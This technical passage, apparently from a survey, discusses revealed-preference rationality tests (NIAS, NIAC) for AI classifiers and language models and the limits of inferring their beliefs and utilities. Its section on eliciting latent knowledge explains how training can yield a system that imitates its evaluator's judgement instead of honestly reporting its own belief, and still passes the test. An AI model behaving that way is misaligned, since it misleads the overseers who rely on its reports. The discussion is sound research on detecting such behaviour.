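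Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, prove a result of this kind for people who divide a budget between accounts that pay out in different states. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser chooses the amounts $x_s$ so that

$$\mu_s\,u'(x_s)=\lambda\,p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the price of a payout in state $s$ and $\lambda$ is the same for every state. If the two sides differ by some factor, one can attribute it to the probability, the utility or the price. The theorem says that if errors of a given maximum size in any one of these explain a data set, then errors of the same maximum size in either of the others explain it too.

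The errors are large. In three experiments with about 3,700 people, each person made 25 choices between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. A typical person's choices can all be explained only if, at least once, the person treated one account as between three and four times as likely to pay out as the other, or misjudged utilities or prices by as much. These are budget choices, so the theorem doesn't cover NIAS directly, but the ambiguity has the same source.

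Caplin and colleagues ask whether to model overconfident networks as updating their beliefs badly or as minimising a distorted loss. More data can at least rule out some versions of each answer. Suppose 75% of the parts that a network scores at 0.9 are faulty. The network might be minimising a cross-entropy loss that gives faulty parts three times the weight of sound ones, because tripling odds of three to one gives nine to one, or a score of 0.9. But if 25% of the parts it scores at 0.1 are faulty, that explanation fails, because the tripled weight would have produced a score of 0.5. A more unusual loss function that rewarded extreme scores could still explain both results.

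### Data that would separate the explanations

If the detector calculates a probability and then applies a threshold, the simplest check is for the engineer to read both. An average probability of 0.4 for the flagged parts would mean that the threshold is at fault, while 0.6 would mean that the probabilities are too high. Language models can state a probability, but it may not match the beliefs they act on.

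Changing the fault rate can distinguish a fixed wrong prior from a distorted loss. Suppose the engineer tells the detector the correct rate for each batch, but it always assumes 50%. It then overstates the odds of a fault ninefold when the true rate is 10%, threefold when it is 25% and not at all when it is 50%. A detector that exaggerates the cost of a missed fault would do so by the same factor at every fault rate. Changing the error costs instead wouldn't distinguish a constant exaggeration of the odds from a constant exaggeration of the cost, because only their product affects what the detector flags.

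If the flags change when the same cases are repeated, some of the failure may be random error in choosing. But repetition can't distinguish a threshold that is consistently too low from a loss that overweights missed faults, because both have the same effect. The engineer can tell them apart only by checking whether the error recurs in other decisions with the same stakes.

Economists have developed richer designs. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) shows that when choices are recorded together with the true state, an analyst can directly test whether the agent's beliefs match the real process, given the agent's private information, and can identify the beliefs if they are incorrect. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) adds a proxy for the event of interest, such as a random intervention that the analyst controls or a piece of evidence of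 uncertain reliability. The analyst uses the proxy to identify the belief, then uses ordinary choices to identify the utility.

Without an experiment, the analyst needs an assumption. Rambachan, for example, assumes that some characteristics of a defendant affect only the judge's predictions. If the judge treats defendants who differ only in those characteristics differently, the difference must then come from the judge's beliefs, so Rambachan can bound how strongly those beliefs respond to risk.

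The right remedy for a failure depends on its explanation. Rambachan estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed his test, using a welfare measure that combines missed court dates and detentions. When the algorithm replaced only their decisions about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, it did at least as well as the judges in the worst case, and up to 20% better. Letting it make all their decisions led to results up to 25% worse under some weightings of the two outcomes.

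### Prediction outside the tested conditions

How far a pass supports prediction depends on what changes. If only the stakes change, the theory limits how accuracy can change. In the ball-guessing experiment, NIAC would require accuracy at 20 points to lie between the 67% observed at 5 points and the 71% observed at 40, sampling error aside. At 200 points, it would require only that accuracy be at least the 75% observed at 95 points.

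Predicting decisions in new kinds of environment is harder. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer could predict about an AI system in a new environment, even under favourable assumptions. They too use an "as if" description, in which the system acts on a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model. They assume that the observer sees the utility and knows what happens after every possible decision in the original environment. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in that environment are correct.

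Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure is coded 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. A second drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table shows two causal models the system might have, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and treatment A listed first:

| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Original outcome, A / B | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
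|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and under both the system originally prefers B. With the drug, a system with the first model still chooses B, but a system with the second switches to A. No amount of further data from the original environment would show which model the system has.

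The observer can still calculate limits. The 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1 are unaffected by the drug, and they contribute 0.2 to the advantage of B. The other 60% could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the system's estimate of the advantage must be between −0.4 and 0.8. More generally, suppose that a share $p$ of cases already had the new value, that the decision doesn't affect this value, and that B did better than A by $\delta$ on average among those cases. The observer can rule out A if

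$$p\,\delta-(1-p)>0.$$

With $p=0.8$ and $\delta=0.5$, the left side is 0.2, so the system will choose B. Bellot and colleagues extend this kind of condition to any number of decisions and to what the system observes beforehand, and prove that the extended condition is necessary and sufficient for ruling a decision out.

They also relax the assumptions. The next table gives the lowest advantage that the system could assign to each treatment, and the observer can rule out the other treatment only if the number is positive:

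| Assumption | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about each treatment's effects | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases with a good outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds whatever the earlier data were, so if the change is unspecified, those data give no basis for prediction. Observing the system in several environments narrows the limits, but some attitudes still can't be inferred from behaviour. For example, one definition of fairness is that the system expects its decision would have worked out equally well had the person belonged to another group. Behaviour can never show whether a system expects this, and perfect fairness by that definition is consistent with any data.

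An observer learns less from a system passing NIAS than from knowing that it is grounded. NIAS requires the system's actions to be optimal on average in the tested cases, whereas grounding requires correct beliefs about every decision, including those the system rarely takes. The limits are therefore optimistic for anyone who knows only that the system passed.

### Beliefs about things the tester can't check

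The beliefs we would most like to recover are about facts that nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues study whether developers can train a system to report such beliefs honestly, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. The developers can base rewards only on what they themselves observe.

Friedl and colleagues give an example in which an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. If every training label is right, the system earns the same reward for saying whether the code is correct as for saying what the engineer would think. The two answers differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favour one fully capable system over another, it may produce one that imitates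 the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. If the evaluator did make mistakes that the system could learn to predict, the imitator is the only fully capable system possible. The first result means that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely, and it doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest systems for some other reason.

The theorem doesn't directly undermine the beliefs recovered by the Caplin–Dean method. It concerns what training produces, whereas the method measures a system that already exists. It is also about direct answers, whereas the method infers beliefs from actions and needs no reports. Most importantly, the Caplin–Dean data include the true state of every test case, so the tester can see everything that matters for the test.

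The same problem arises if the "true" state is somebody's judgement. Suppose an inspector who overlooks hairline cracks labelled the factory's test set. In a batch without such cracks, a detector that looks for faults and one that predicts the inspector's verdict can produce identical tables and revealed posteriors. In a batch of 40 parts with obvious cracks and 60 with hairline ones, the fault detector flags all 100. The inspector labels only 40 of them faulty, so with equal costs the detector fails NIAS. The detector that predicts the inspector's verdict flags only those 40 and passes NIAS, but it lets 60 faulty parts through.

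### A stable utility function

A pass is even weaker evidence about a system's aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against treating a passed rationality test "as evidence that an LLM has a stable utility function" in the sense of welfare economics, where higher utility means that the agent is better off. Part of the difficulty is that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. Tests of language models have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase, and it isn't obvious that different prompts present the same agent with different budgets.

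The caution applies to classifiers too, because even a utility function that fits perfectly is incomplete. The survey gives the example of a decision maker who keeps or replaces an engine. The choices reveal how much better one action is than the other at a given mileage, but not whether the decision maker would rather have a low-mileage engine or a high-mileage one. Similarly, adding any fixed amount to the utility of both actions whenever a part is faulty leaves NIAS, NIS and NIAC unchanged. A detector could therefore get more utility from faulty parts or from sound ones and still flag the same parts. To find out which, the factory would have to give it a decision that affects the fault rate, such as when to service the machines.
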